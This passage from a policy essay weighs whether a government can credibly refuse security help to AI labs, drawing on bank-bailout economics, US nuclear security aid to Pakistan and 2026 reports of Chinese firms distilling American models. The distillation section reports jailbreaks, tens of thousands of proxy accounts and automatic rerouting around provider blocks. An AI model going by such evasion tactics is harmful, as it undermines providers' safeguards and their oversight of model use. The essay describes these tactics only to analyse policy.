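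In this example with invented numbers, there are five equal banks. Relying on short-term loans adds $1 billion to a bank's yearly profit. Each year there is a 20% chance of a crisis, which costs the owners of a bank that relies on these loans $10 billion unless the central bank cuts rates. A rate cut costs the economy $25 billion, and each bank that fails costs it $10 billion. The central bank will therefore cut rates if three or more banks would otherwise fail, but not for one or two.

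A bank that takes this risk alone gains $1 billion but expects to lose $2 billion, so it is better off being careful. If at least two other banks take the risk, another can join them and gain $1 billion without expecting a loss, because the central bank will have to rescue them all. No bank benefits from changing course alone when all are careful or when all are reckless, so the outcome depends on what each bank expects the others to do.

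Farhi and Tirole show that banks would even choose investments that go wrong at the same time as everyone else's. Ordinary financial theory predicts the opposite, since an investment that does well while others do badly is especially valuable. Farhi and Tirole's main results also hold if the government can give money directly to individual banks, because it can't be sure which ones need it. Breaking big banks into smaller ones doesn't help in their model, because the small banks would take the same risks together.

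AI labs can't rely on numbers in quite the way banks can, but they also have less need to. An intelligence agency can warn a single lab or test its defences without doing the same for the whole industry, so even a lone holdout may be worth helping. If spies target whichever lab is easiest to steal from, a lone holdout has more bargaining power than one of several, whereas a lone reckless bank in Farhi and Tirole's model has the least. Their logic would apply better to help with a large fixed cost, such as a secure site that several labs could share, which a government might refuse to build for one holdout but find hard to refuse if there were four.

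### Acting before the crisis

Farhi and Tirole conclude that the government should limit short-term borrowing in advance and, if regulation is costly, start with the institutions it would be most tempted to rescue.

Chari and Kehoe (2013) reach a related conclusion through a different mechanism in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*. In their model, managers work harder because firms that do badly go bankrupt. Bankruptcy wastes resources, but the extra effort makes it worthwhile. Once a firm has done badly, however, bankruptcy can no longer affect the manager's effort, so a well-meaning government wants to avoid the waste by buying up the firm's debt and renegotiating the manager's contract. Managers expect this, so the prospect of bankruptcy no longer motivates them.

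If the government could bind itself, it would do best to leave private contracts alone. Since it can't, it should limit how much debt firms may have relative to their value. Firms with less debt are less likely to go bankrupt, so the government has less waste to prevent and loses its reason to step in. Chari and Kehoe would make the limits tightest when bankruptcies would otherwise waste the most. The published version of their paper, *Bailouts, time inconsistency, and optimal regulation* (2016), adds that a government does better if it can rewrite a failing firm's contracts. Even then, a government that can't bind itself needs to limit borrowing and tax firms on their size to get the best outcome open to it.

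In the three-move game, such rules reduce the harm a refusal would do, so the government can refuse without acting against its own interests. Security rules could do the same for AI labs, though an already well-guarded lab would also gain less from the state's help and so have less reason to sign an agreement to get it.

Rules made in advance can also weaken. *Easing Capital, Reviving Risk* (Malaney, 2026) describes a recent move to relax capital rules for large American banks as another step in a long retreat from the promises made after 2008. A capital rule makes a bank fund some of its activities with shareholders' money instead of borrowed money. It is much easier for a government to keep such a rule on an ordinary day than to let a bank collapse, but banks have to comply with the rule every day, so they have a lasting reason to lobby against it.

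A government that can't make a binding promise may still benefit from not knowing how bad a crisis is. In *Uncertainty as commitment*, Nosal and Ordonez (2016) note that when the first bank gets into trouble, officials often can't tell whether the problem is confined to it, so they may wait to see what happens to the others. This delay hurts the weakest bank, so every bank tries to be a little safer than its peers. In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks that fail want others to fail with them, while here each bank fears failing before the others do.

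Doubt of this kind could also make labs more careful. If officials were unsure which labs foreign spies were after, each lab would have a reason not to be the worst guarded. But this would reward good security, not signing a separate agreement on how to build and release models. Relying on doubt would also be dangerous, because a lab could be robbed before officials acted. SVB's depositors waited only a weekend for the government to decide, and they got their money. The classified tests that the US now uses to identify the most capable models would also remove some of the doubt, since officials can use the results to see which labs most need protection.

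### Evidence that a refusal can gain belief

Economists can estimate how far creditors believe in rescues, because that belief affects the price of bank debt. A lender charges a bank more than the safe interest rate, and the difference is called the credit spread. Roughly,

credit spread = chance of insolvency × chance of no rescue × share lost if there is no rescue.

Suppose a bank has a 4% chance of becoming insolvent in a year, and its creditors would then lose half their money without a rescue. If they think there is only a 5% chance that the government won't rescue the bank, they will charge an extra 0.1% in annual interest to cover their expected loss. If they raise that estimate to 13%, they will charge an extra 0.26%, even though the bank is no more likely to fail.

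Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, used this relationship to study six of the largest American banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, from 2001 to 2022. They built a model of what a bank's shares and debt should be worth, and fitted it to the banks' accounts and the market prices of their debt, shares and share options. This lets them separate a bank's risk of insolvency from what its creditors expect to happen afterwards. In an early description of the model, a rescue pays the bondholders in full and gives all the shares to the government.

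*Still too big to fail?* (American Economic Association, 2025) estimates that the chance the government would let an insolvent bank's creditors take losses was about 5% before the 2008 crisis. It rose to around 10% afterwards and eventually to as much as 20%. For the same risk of insolvency, the banks' cost of borrowing from professional lenders rose by roughly 170%. So creditors began to take the possibility of losses more seriously, but the estimated chance of a rescue was still about 87% on average.

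The change is more reliable than the 87%. The estimated level depends heavily on what creditors would lose without a rescue, which is hard to know. In slides on an earlier version of the study, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2019) assumed a chance of rescue after the crisis and worked out what it must have been before. For the eight American banks that mattered most to the world's financial system, a 20% chance after the crisis implied a 63% chance before it, and a zero chance after implied 49% before. Those levels are far below the published ones, but in both cases the chance of no rescue about doubles, and the published study finds that it more than doubled.

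*Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* (Falasconi, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by combining the prices of options on bank shares with the price of insurance against bank defaults. Falasconi finds that the losses creditors expected in a default rose from about 10% before the crisis to around 30% for much of the 2010s. Spreads rose by 34 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) after 2010, and he attributes 28 of those to weaker expectations of rescue. However, the paper is a draft, and another passage puts their share of the rise at only about 40%.

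After 2008, American authorities backed their promise of no more rescues with new laws and rules. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 gave the FDIC the power to take over a large failing financial firm and make its creditors bear losses. It also made the biggest banks write resolution plans, often called living wills, for winding them up without a panic. Regulators later required the very largest banks to issue loss-absorbing debt, long-term bonds that the authorities can write off or turn into shares if the bank fails. The parent company issues these bonds, so in principle its owners and bondholders can take the losses while its subsidiary banks stay open and depositors keep their money.

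These measures made the threat more credible by making it less damaging to carry out. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest American banks, says that their shares and loss-absorbing debt could cover $851 billion of losses before the crisis and can cover $2 trillion now. Yet the price of insurance against one of them defaulting rose from about 0.25% a year in 2007 to about 1% in 2022. The group concludes that creditors expect bailouts less than they used to. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but a rise in the price of insurance while banks became safer is what one would expect if creditors had become less confident of a rescue.

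The timing suggests that creditors responded more to working arrangements than to the law itself, though the studies don't measure how much the plans or the debt each contributed. In an earlier version of their work, Acharya, Anginer and a co-author reported that passing Dodd–Frank did not significantly change investors' expectations. With more years of data, they found that large financial firms had paid too little for their risks before the act took effect, but that this advantage had disappeared after 2012.

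SVB's rescue does not directly contradict any of this. SVB was not one of the banks in the Berndt study and had no duty to issue loss-absorbing debt. The government protected its depositors, but its shareholders and bondholders lost their money. Still, the rescue shows that the threat to refuse bailouts had become more credible only for certain creditors of a few very large banks that had made preparations, and the next crisis began at a bank outside that group.

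Credit Suisse is a harder case for the reforms. It was on the international list, with a balance sheet of about $800 billion, and Swiss authorities had a plan for making its bondholders pay to recapitalise it. In March 2023 they instead arranged a takeover by UBS with state support, though they did wipe out one class of bonds worth about 16 billion Swiss francs. In a 2020 note in EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, Duffie had wondered whether governments would have the resolve to use such recapitalisation plans. *Twelve years after the financial crisis* had also argued that winding up the most important banks was still not viable, because the procedures lacked political acceptance.

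This evidence shows that people can come to take a refusal more seriously, which is encouraging for a government threatening an AI lab. But it took years of legislation and about a trillion dollars of extra loss-absorbing capacity to move creditors from near certainty of a rescue to somewhat less certainty. Governments can also use market prices to judge whether people believe they will refuse to rescue a bank. No such market exists for the risk that a state will leave a lab unprotected, so officials might discover that a lab had never believed them only when it refused to sign.

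### Bankruptcy and theft

AI companies have already had a small too-big-to-fail dispute. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. Her comment suggested that the government might step in if the company's finances faltered. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed away from the idea. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout of AI firms, saying that others would replace any that failed.

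Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, doubts that OpenAI wanted a bailout. It gains more from looking too important to fail, because that reassures investors and business partners and makes politicians reluctant to withdraw their support. The same mechanism let big banks borrow cheaply before 2008. Leicht thinks an actual rescue would be unlikely, because it would be unpopular and other companies could use much of what a failed lab left behind, including its data centres and staff. He is less sure than Sacks that the government could save American AI while ignoring OpenAI, since the company has so many deals with other firms that its collapse might bring down much of the industry.

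Still, Sacks had a reasonable argument about bankruptcy. If one lab closes, its customers can go to another, and the country keeps most of its ability to build AI. But if a foreign government steals a lab's weights, the other labs can't get them back, however good their own models are. Having five frontier labs limits the harm from one bankruptcy but gives a foreign intelligence service five places to steal a similar model from. The government could therefore be believed when it says it won't pay OpenAI's debts but not when it says it won't help guard OpenAI's weights.

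Security help also differs from bank rescues in its timing. Officials can wait until a bank is visibly failing and then stop the run with an announcement, as they did with SVB, but help against spies has to come before anyone knows whether a theft would have happened. In one respect, this makes refusal easier, because officials face no visible crisis and no deadline for giving in. They can refuse for months before anything goes wrong, and a theft may then go unnoticed. A government that discounts harms it can't see might therefore hold out longer against a lab than it could against a bank, even though a hidden theft is no less harmful.

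The government also loses its best answer to moral hazard. When it rescued Continental and AIG, it took most of the shares and replaced senior managers, so it could keep each firm going without protecting the people who had run it. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose a similar approach for AI in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026). The state would take over the two labs if they failed financially, with no golden parachute for executives or investors.

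Protective help carries no such penalty. A lab that gets classified warnings and a visit from government hackers keeps its owners, managers and business, and is better off than before. The government could ask for shares or a large fee in exchange, but AIG accepted harsh terms because it was about to run out of money. A lab that hasn't been robbed can turn the offer down, and the government would still want the lab's weights protected.

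## Nuclear security help for Pakistan and the former Soviet Union

Helping another country guard its nuclear weapons is a closer parallel to helping an AI lab with security than a bank rescue is, because the help has to come before a theft and the recipient can turn it down. Because a thief might have used the weapons against Americans, the United States has twice since 1991 paid to protect foreign nuclear weapons that it would have preferred not to exist.

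The Soviet Union had built the first of these arsenals largely to threaten the United States. After a failed coup in Moscow in 1991, American politicians feared that a collapsing state would lose control of it. That November Congress passed the Nunn–Lugar amendment to help secure and destroy the weapons, with the Senate voting 86 to 8 in favour. The Cato Institute, which criticised the programme, acknowledged that even the firmest opponents of foreign aid saw the value of the emergency effort. The first $400 million came from the Pentagon's budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012), spending later grew to more than $1 billion a year across three government departments.

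Nunn–Lugar shows that a government will readily pay to guard a former enemy's weapons, but it doesn't show whether a threat to withhold that help is credible, because the United States had never threatened to leave the weapons unguarded. Pakistan is a better test, because the United States had passed laws to punish it for building a bomb and enforced them for years.

### Eleven years of sanctions

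Pakistan probably decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1972, a month after it lost what is now Bangladesh in a war with India. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which banned most economic and military aid unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device and that aid would reduce the risk of Pakistan getting one. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this every year until October 1990, when Bush could no longer do so, according to the Arms Control Association.

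The government had been slow to act on its own information. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2016) cites a 1986 memorandum in which the American arms control agency concluded that Pakistan had broken a promise about uranium enrichment and had made enough highly enriched uranium for at least one nuclear device. The later certifications may have been literally true, since uranium is not a finished device, but they let the government put off a punishment it had threatened.

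*India and Pakistan* (Rennack, 2002) describes how the sanctions then grew and shrank. In 1995 Congress limited the Pressler ban to military aid. In May 1998 India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices, which automatically cut off most American aid, arms sales and government credit to both. Congress began to loosen these sanctions within two months, because American wheat growers wanted to bid in auctions where Pakistan was a major buyer. By October 1999 the president had permanent authority to waive all the sanctions that followed from the tests. But General Pervez Musharraf seized power in Pakistan that month, and the coup and the country's unpaid debts triggered further bans on aid.

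After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's cooperation against the Taliban in neighbouring Afghanistan. President George W. Bush waived the nuclear sanctions on 22 September, and Congress soon let him waive the coup sanctions too. In the main categories Rennack lists, American aid to Pakistan was $3.5 million in 2001, all of it for fighting the drug trade. The administration requested $305 million for 2003.

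The United States carried out a costly threat against Pakistan for most of a decade, and Pakistan still built and tested nuclear weapons. A 2013 State Department report, which Kerr and Nikitin quote, found that decades of international pressure "had little direct impact" on Indian and Pakistani attitudes to nuclear weapons. A credible threat can still fail to change the other side's mind if it wants the forbidden thing enough.

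The end of the sanctions is weaker evidence that fear of nuclear theft makes governments give in, because officials lifted them mainly to gain an ally in Afghanistan. Rennack also notes that sanctions generally exempted emergency food, child health and programmes against the spread of nuclear weapons. Congress had already decided that some kinds of aid were too useful to withhold as a punishment.

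### The secret programme

In mid-October 2001, Secretary of State Colin Powell met Musharraf in Islamabad. Powell offered to invite Pakistani officials to see how the United States kept its own nuclear weapons and facilities safe, according to Wagner's *U.S. Offers Nuclear Security Assistance to Pakistan*. Fox News reported that when a reporter asked Pakistan's foreign minister whether his government had accepted, he replied, "who would refuse?"

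In November 2007, David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million over six years on a highly classified programme to help secure Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The purchases included helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material, according to Fox News' *U.S. Is Secretly Helping Pakistan Guard Nuclear Arms*. The programme also trained Pakistanis in the United States and paid for a nuclear security training centre in Pakistan, which Reuters' *U.S. helps Pakistan protect nuclear arms* described as "still far from operational".

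The Pakistan programme cost less than $17 million a year, while Nunn–Lugar had started at $400 million. In Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), a spokesperson for Pakistan's Foreign Office called the Times story exaggerated and described the cooperation as essentially "rudimentary training and ideas", with some basic equipment to stop smuggling.

The United States had a very good reason to end the programme in 2004, when the world learned that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading Pakistani nuclear official, had supplied Libya, North Korea and Iran with designs and materials for enriching uranium. Pakistan declared its investigation closed two years later and never gave American officials direct access to him. Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee repeatedly tried to make aid conditional on such access, according to the Stimson Center. Yet the secret help continued, and between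 2003 and 2006 Pakistan was the second-largest recipient of American aid for improving export controls. Khan's exports had made Pakistan look less deserving of help but more dangerous to leave alone, and, as in the three-move game, the danger mattered more to the government.

Secrecy made this easier. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times‘s Three-Year Silence on Pakistan’s Nukes* (2007) recounts that the New York Times held its story about the programme for more than three years because the administration said publication could harm the effort. Publicity might also have embarrassed Musharraf, who faced violent anti-American opposition at home. NBC had reported the programme's existence in February 2004, but without many of the details.

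### The locks that Washington held back

American officials argued over whether to share permissive action links, or PALs, which keep a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. Anyone who stole a warhead with a good PAL would have great difficulty setting it off. The officials worried that sharing the technology might itself be a security risk and might be illegal.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping other states with "control over such weapons", as the Arms Control Association (2001) explained. Pakistan has tested nuclear weapons but never signed the treaty, which still counts it as a non-nuclear-weapon state. American law adds further restrictions. According to Columbia Journalism Review, what the United States can supply depends in practice on whether the equipment has any use outside a nuclear weapon. It could often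 supply fences and radiation detectors, which many sites need, but not a device that works only inside a nuclear weapon, even if the device is meant for safety.

George Bunn, who helped draft the treaty, told Columbia Journalism Review it was unclear whether the treaty allowed even talks about how PALs work. He was fairly confident that other American laws and international agreements prohibited them. Steve Coll, who had written about the programme for the New Yorker, said that some officials also had Iran in mind. The United States was using the treaty to put pressure on Iran, and could have lost that advantage by bending the treaty for Pakistan. In the three-move game, this is R, the value of the lesson that others learn from a refusal.

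Reports conflict on what happened next. Coll and the Times reported that the US government had concluded sharing the devices would be legally problematic. But Robert Windrem of NBC reported that in 2003 the United States had secretly given Pakistani scientists technology and training to develop PALs themselves. He thought the difference between sharing ideas and sharing hardware was largely semantic. According to Kerr and Nikitin, former Pakistani military officials say that Pakistan developed its PALs without American help.

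If the United States did withhold PALs from Pakistan, the refusal probably did it little harm. Windrem argued that any country able to build a nuclear weapon could easily make a PAL, and the general who ran Pakistan's arsenal said much the same. The treaty behind the legal barrier also served American purposes in many other countries, so officials had a lasting reason to respect it even when it got in the way of making Pakistan's weapons safer. A law against helping one AI lab would not give officials that reason.

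### What Pakistan would not accept

The United States was offering to guard Pakistan's nuclear weapons while Pakistan feared that the Americans might destroy them. After the September 2001 attacks, Pakistan's leaders didn't know whether the United States would bomb their nuclear sites if Pakistan refused to help against the Taliban. Musharraf said he changed sides partly to protect the nuclear programme. He also reportedly ordered the military to move the weapons to at least six secret new locations.

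That fear may have made theft easier. Kerr and Nikitin warn that spreading weapons and their parts over more sites can give thieves more places to break in. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center made a related point about a crisis with India, when the military would want to move its weapons so that an enemy couldn't target them. Weapons on the move are harder to guard than those in a well-defended store. A helper that also looks like a possible attacker can therefore increase the risk of theft it is trying to reduce.

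American statements did little to calm Pakistan. In 2005 a senator asked Condoleezza Rice, who was about to become secretary of state, what would happen to Pakistan's nuclear weapons after a radical Islamist coup. She said the administration was "prepared to try to deal with it". Reports of American plans to secure the arsenal by force kept appearing, and Pakistan's government kept insisting that it needed no such assistance. The American raid that killed Osama bin Laden inside Pakistan in 2011 started a public debate there about whether the United States could mount a similar raid on the country's nuclear weapons.

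Accepting help could have made such an operation easier. Visiting experts would learn where the weapons were and how Pakistan guarded them. The designers of a foreign lock might also know how to disable the warhead when Pakistan wanted to use it. Domestic politics added to the problem. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that substantial direct help would let the government's opponents claim that the Americans were trying to take control of the arsenal.

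Pakistan therefore accepted training and basic equipment but made access to its nuclear sites a "red line". In 2009 one official said Pakistan would "pick and choose" security measures and accept only those that were "non-intrusive". Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence chief at the Energy Department, said there was little transparency about how Pakistan spent the American money, though he still thought it "well spent". Agence France-Presse reported a growing debate in Washington about whether Pakistan's secrecy had made the cooperation less effective.

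An AI lab could have similar worries about accepting help, which would weaken a government's threat to withhold it. Government hackers who test the lab's defences will learn how its systems work, and officials might later use that knowledge to regulate the lab or help a competitor. In the main example of the three-move game, help is worth $4 billion to the lab and joining the agreement costs it $2 billion. If letting the government in also costs the lab $3 billion in exposed secrets, help is worth only $1 billion to it. That is less than the cost of joining, so the lab won't join even if it is certain that the government will carry out its threat.

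### Condemn, strike or assist

Five years before the secret programme began, *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996) analysed the choice the programme would pose. It starts from a side effect of the international effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Denying countries critical materials may stop some of them, but it makes those that defy the ban more likely to build unsafe arsenals.

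The United States then has three options. It can keep condemning the new nuclear state in the hope that it gives up its weapons, attack to stop it from getting any, or accept that prevention has failed and help make the weapons safe. In Feaver and Niou's models the right choice depends on three things:

- whether the American government is "purist" or "pragmatist" about the spread of nuclear weapons;
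- the new nuclear state's size, its affinity with the United States and its tolerance of risk;
- how far it has got, from having no weapon yet, through building and starting to deploy weapons, to full deployment.

The three-move game needs one more term to show how these factors can favour assistance. Let s be the chance that continued pressure would make the country disarm, and N the value of that to the United States. If helping the country means giving up that chance, then helping is better than condemning when

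(p₀ − p₁)H > k + sN + R.

The other symbols mean the same as in the three-move game. This formula and the numbers below are illustrative and don't come from Feaver and Niou. Suppose a stolen weapon would do $1 trillion of harm and disarmament would be worth $50 billion.

| | Before the country has a weapon | After full deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of theft if the United States helps | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
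| Harm prevented | $1bn | $10bn |
| Chance that pressure works | 30% | 2% |
| Value of that chance (sN) | $15bn | $1bn |
| Lesson to other states (R) | $5bn | $5bn |
| Cost of help (k) | $0.1bn | $0.1bn |
| Better policy | Condemn | Assist |

Before the country has a weapon, there is little to steal and pressure might still work. After deployment, there is much more to steal and the country is unlikely to give up the weapon. A purist government would hold out longer. If it valued disarmament at $150 billion and the lesson at $15 billion, the right side would be $18.1 billion even after deployment, and the government would keep condemning.

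Assistance must also be better than an attack. The country's size and its relations with the United States matter most, since a large arsenal is hard to destroy completely and attacking a partner loses its cooperation. By late 2001 Pakistan had tested its weapons, withstood eleven years of sanctions, become a partner in the Afghan war and hidden its arsenal at new sites. By this reasoning, the United States had little to gain from more pressure and a lot to lose from an attack. The coded locks were different because R was unusually high for them.

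Feaver and Niou analyse a small enemy such as North Korea as a signalling game, in which each side's actions give the other clues about its hidden preferences. North Korea wants the United States never to attack, and the United States wants North Korea never to deploy nuclear weapons, so each has a reason to hide how far it is prepared to go. Similarly, a government can bluff about whether it will stop helping an AI lab, and the lab can bluff about how badly it wants the help.

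### How a lab differs from Pakistan

The timing of the secret programme in Pakistan is some evidence that a government can withhold security help. The programme began more than three years after Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, and over a decade after President George H. W. Bush stopped certifying that the country had no bomb. The warheads were already worth stealing in 1998, but officials didn't see the danger as urgent until the September 11 attacks. A government might likewise leave an uncooperative lab without help for years, until it received an alarming report.

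Pakistan had more reason to protect its arsenal than a lab has to protect its weights. It relied on the weapons to deter India, and by 2015 its security and intelligence divisions for the arsenal had more than 25,000 people. American officials often praised these efforts while admitting that they knew little about the weapons. Without inspections, nobody in Washington could say how much of the improvement was due to American money. The case is therefore good evidence that the United States chose to help, but it is of little use for judging how much that help achieved.

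The main difference between these countries and AI labs is legal. The United States couldn't order Pakistan to secure its warheads or admit inspectors, so it could only offer help on terms that Pakistan would accept. But an American AI lab has to obey American law, so Congress could require it to meet a security standard and admit inspectors, with fines if it refused. The government would then no longer have to choose between rewarding an uncooperative lab and leaving its model exposed.

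## Chinese copying of American models in 2026: does it matter which lab is robbed?

The case for protecting a holdout depends on H, the harm that a theft would do to the whole country. If H is small for some labs, the government can leave them unprotected without hurting itself much. Nobody can measure H directly, because no rival state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier lab's weights. But Chinese companies have been copying American models by other means since at least late 2024, and their progress gives some idea of how much a stolen model would add.

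### The copying campaigns

The copiers use distillation, which means sending a strong model many questions and training a weaker one on its answers. AI labs also distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's leading model breaks the competitor's terms of use, but it may not be a crime. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) was unsure whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage cover it.

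In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have passed for ordinary customers.

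The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, he described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and the use of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless, as O'Brien reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models made in U.S* (2026).

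In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, named six Chinese companies that they said had taken billions of tokens of output from American models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the details for each company. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes GPT, Google makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok.

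| Chinese company | American models it copied from | What it was trying to improve |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT, Gemini | Its Kimi K2 and K3 models |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT | Customer service and multi-step tasks in its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT | Coding and multi-step tasks in its Step 4 model |
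| Z.AI | Claude, GPT | Step-by-step reasoning |

All six companies copied from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, three from Google and one from xAI. The copiers preferred some labs, but none relied on only one. Moonshot used 18 different American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. MiniMax switched its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The companies also spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and unofficial resellers, and when an American provider blocked one route, they automatically switched to another. A lab that defended itself well would therefore probably send some copiers to its competitors.

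The public evidence has gaps. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld points out that they offered no direct evidence that it had ordered them. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique. Some of the models on DeepSeek's list, including GPT-5, came out after it released R1 in January 2025, so their answers can only have gone into later versions.

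It is harder to say how much copying has contributed to the Chinese models. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks Washington exaggerates the role of copying. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and says Moonshot developed its own way of coordinating many AI agents. He expects that ending the copying would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

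In the spring, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* noted that the public record didn't show how much any particular Chinese lab relied on distillation. Reports since then show what each company took, but not how much worse its models would have been without it.

### What copiers get and what thieves get

A company that distils a model sees only that model's answers. It needs a reasonably good model of its own to train on them, and it has to choose questions that bring out the abilities it wants. The trained model may be much weaker at things the company never asked about. Kratsios said that the copies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also said that they don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is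 conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Both can be true if the usual tests mostly cover the abilities that the companies copied.

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that the lab blocks for its customers. A lab also has more ways to resist distillation than theft. It can close suspicious accounts, and the agencies suggested giving suspected copiers subtly worse answers without telling them. A lab can also avoid distillation altogether by not selling access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic was withholding Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, from general release. Lohn observed that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do.

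The damage from distillation so far is therefore a poor guide to the harm a theft of model weights would do. It probably understates the harm from losing an unreleased model. But for a model already on sale, successful distillation leaves less for a thief to gain. If the government and the labs stopped distillation, Chinese companies might fall further behind, and stealing the weights would become more attractive.

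### Why a stolen model might add little

China already has good models of its own. Lohn said in April that they had tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders, while Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI wrote that the performance gap between the two countries' best models had "effectively closed". In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused a dispute in Washington over whether to punish Chinese labs, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models if they were cheaper. Anyone can download K3's weights, so a Chinese agency that stole an American model would gain only that model's advantage over K3, and only until Chinese labs caught up.

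In hacking, Chinese models may be about five months behind American ones. The chairmen of the two House committees cite an American frontier developer's September report on the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.AI in the advisory). The developer found that the model could build complete exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system, about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in areas such as cybersecurity.

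That comparison comes from a competitor of Zhipu that the chairmen don't name. They also cite the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but it only called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, which doesn't mean the model equals Mythos. If the comparison is right, a spy who stole Mythos Preview when it was new would have gained about five months in hacking ability alone.

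Chinese companies may also have limited use for the very best model. Lohn thinks American labs want the most capable systems regardless of cost, while Chinese companies want as many users as possible and offer free models that are good enough for most purposes. The Chinese government blocks American AI services and has been reluctant to depend on American chips. A stolen model that was expensive to run would do little for that strategy, though it could still be very useful to an intelligence service.

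A thief also needs computing power to run the model. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop them from using such chips remotely, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Some companies get around the controls, and Lohn says Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. A chip shortage would make it harder to offer a stolen model to millions of customers, but it would hinder a spy agency much less if the agency wanted to use the model against a few hundred targets. Chip controls therefore reduce the commercial part of H more than the security part.

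### Stolen methods

The methods used to build a model may be as valuable to a rival as its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls these methods "algorithmic insights", which include better model designs, ways of selecting training data, and techniques for improving a model after its main training. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that acquired eight months' worth of them at once could train an equally good model with roughly half the computing power, and could reuse many of the methods in its next model.

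A rival needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use stolen training methods. The biggest Chinese labs have all three but are short of chips, so methods that save computing power should be especially useful to them. A smaller group might get more from stolen weights, because it could use the model without training one.

If a rival can get a lab's methods anyway, guarding its weights prevents only part of the harm. There is still a case for protecting a holdout, because spies who get into a badly protected lab can take both weights and methods, and the weights can reveal some of the methods. Methods can also leak through a casual conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human spying a serious danger from attackers at every level. Vetting and counter-intelligence, where the state has the advantage, are therefore especially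 useful for protecting methods.

Stolen methods also make it harder for a government to decide which labs it can safely neglect. A lab with weaker models than the leaders may still have discovered a technique that no other lab has. Officials can test how good its models are, but they may not learn from those tests which of its unpublished ideas would help a competitor.

### What five months can be worth

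A lead of a few months is valuable if defenders can use it. When an AI model finds flaws in widely used software, somebody has to write the fixes, test them and install them on systems that may be hard to shut down. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos so they could start this work before attackers had a similar tool. If China had stolen Mythos then, its hackers could have started looking for the same flaws at the same time.

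Lohn notes that companies such as Anthropic have a backlog of thousands of newly discovered vulnerabilities, partly because software maintainers can't fix them fast enough. An intruder who found that list would have ways into other organisations' systems that he might not have to search for himself, whether or not he also took the model. The harm would come from that lab's records, so it would be no smaller however good Chinese models were.

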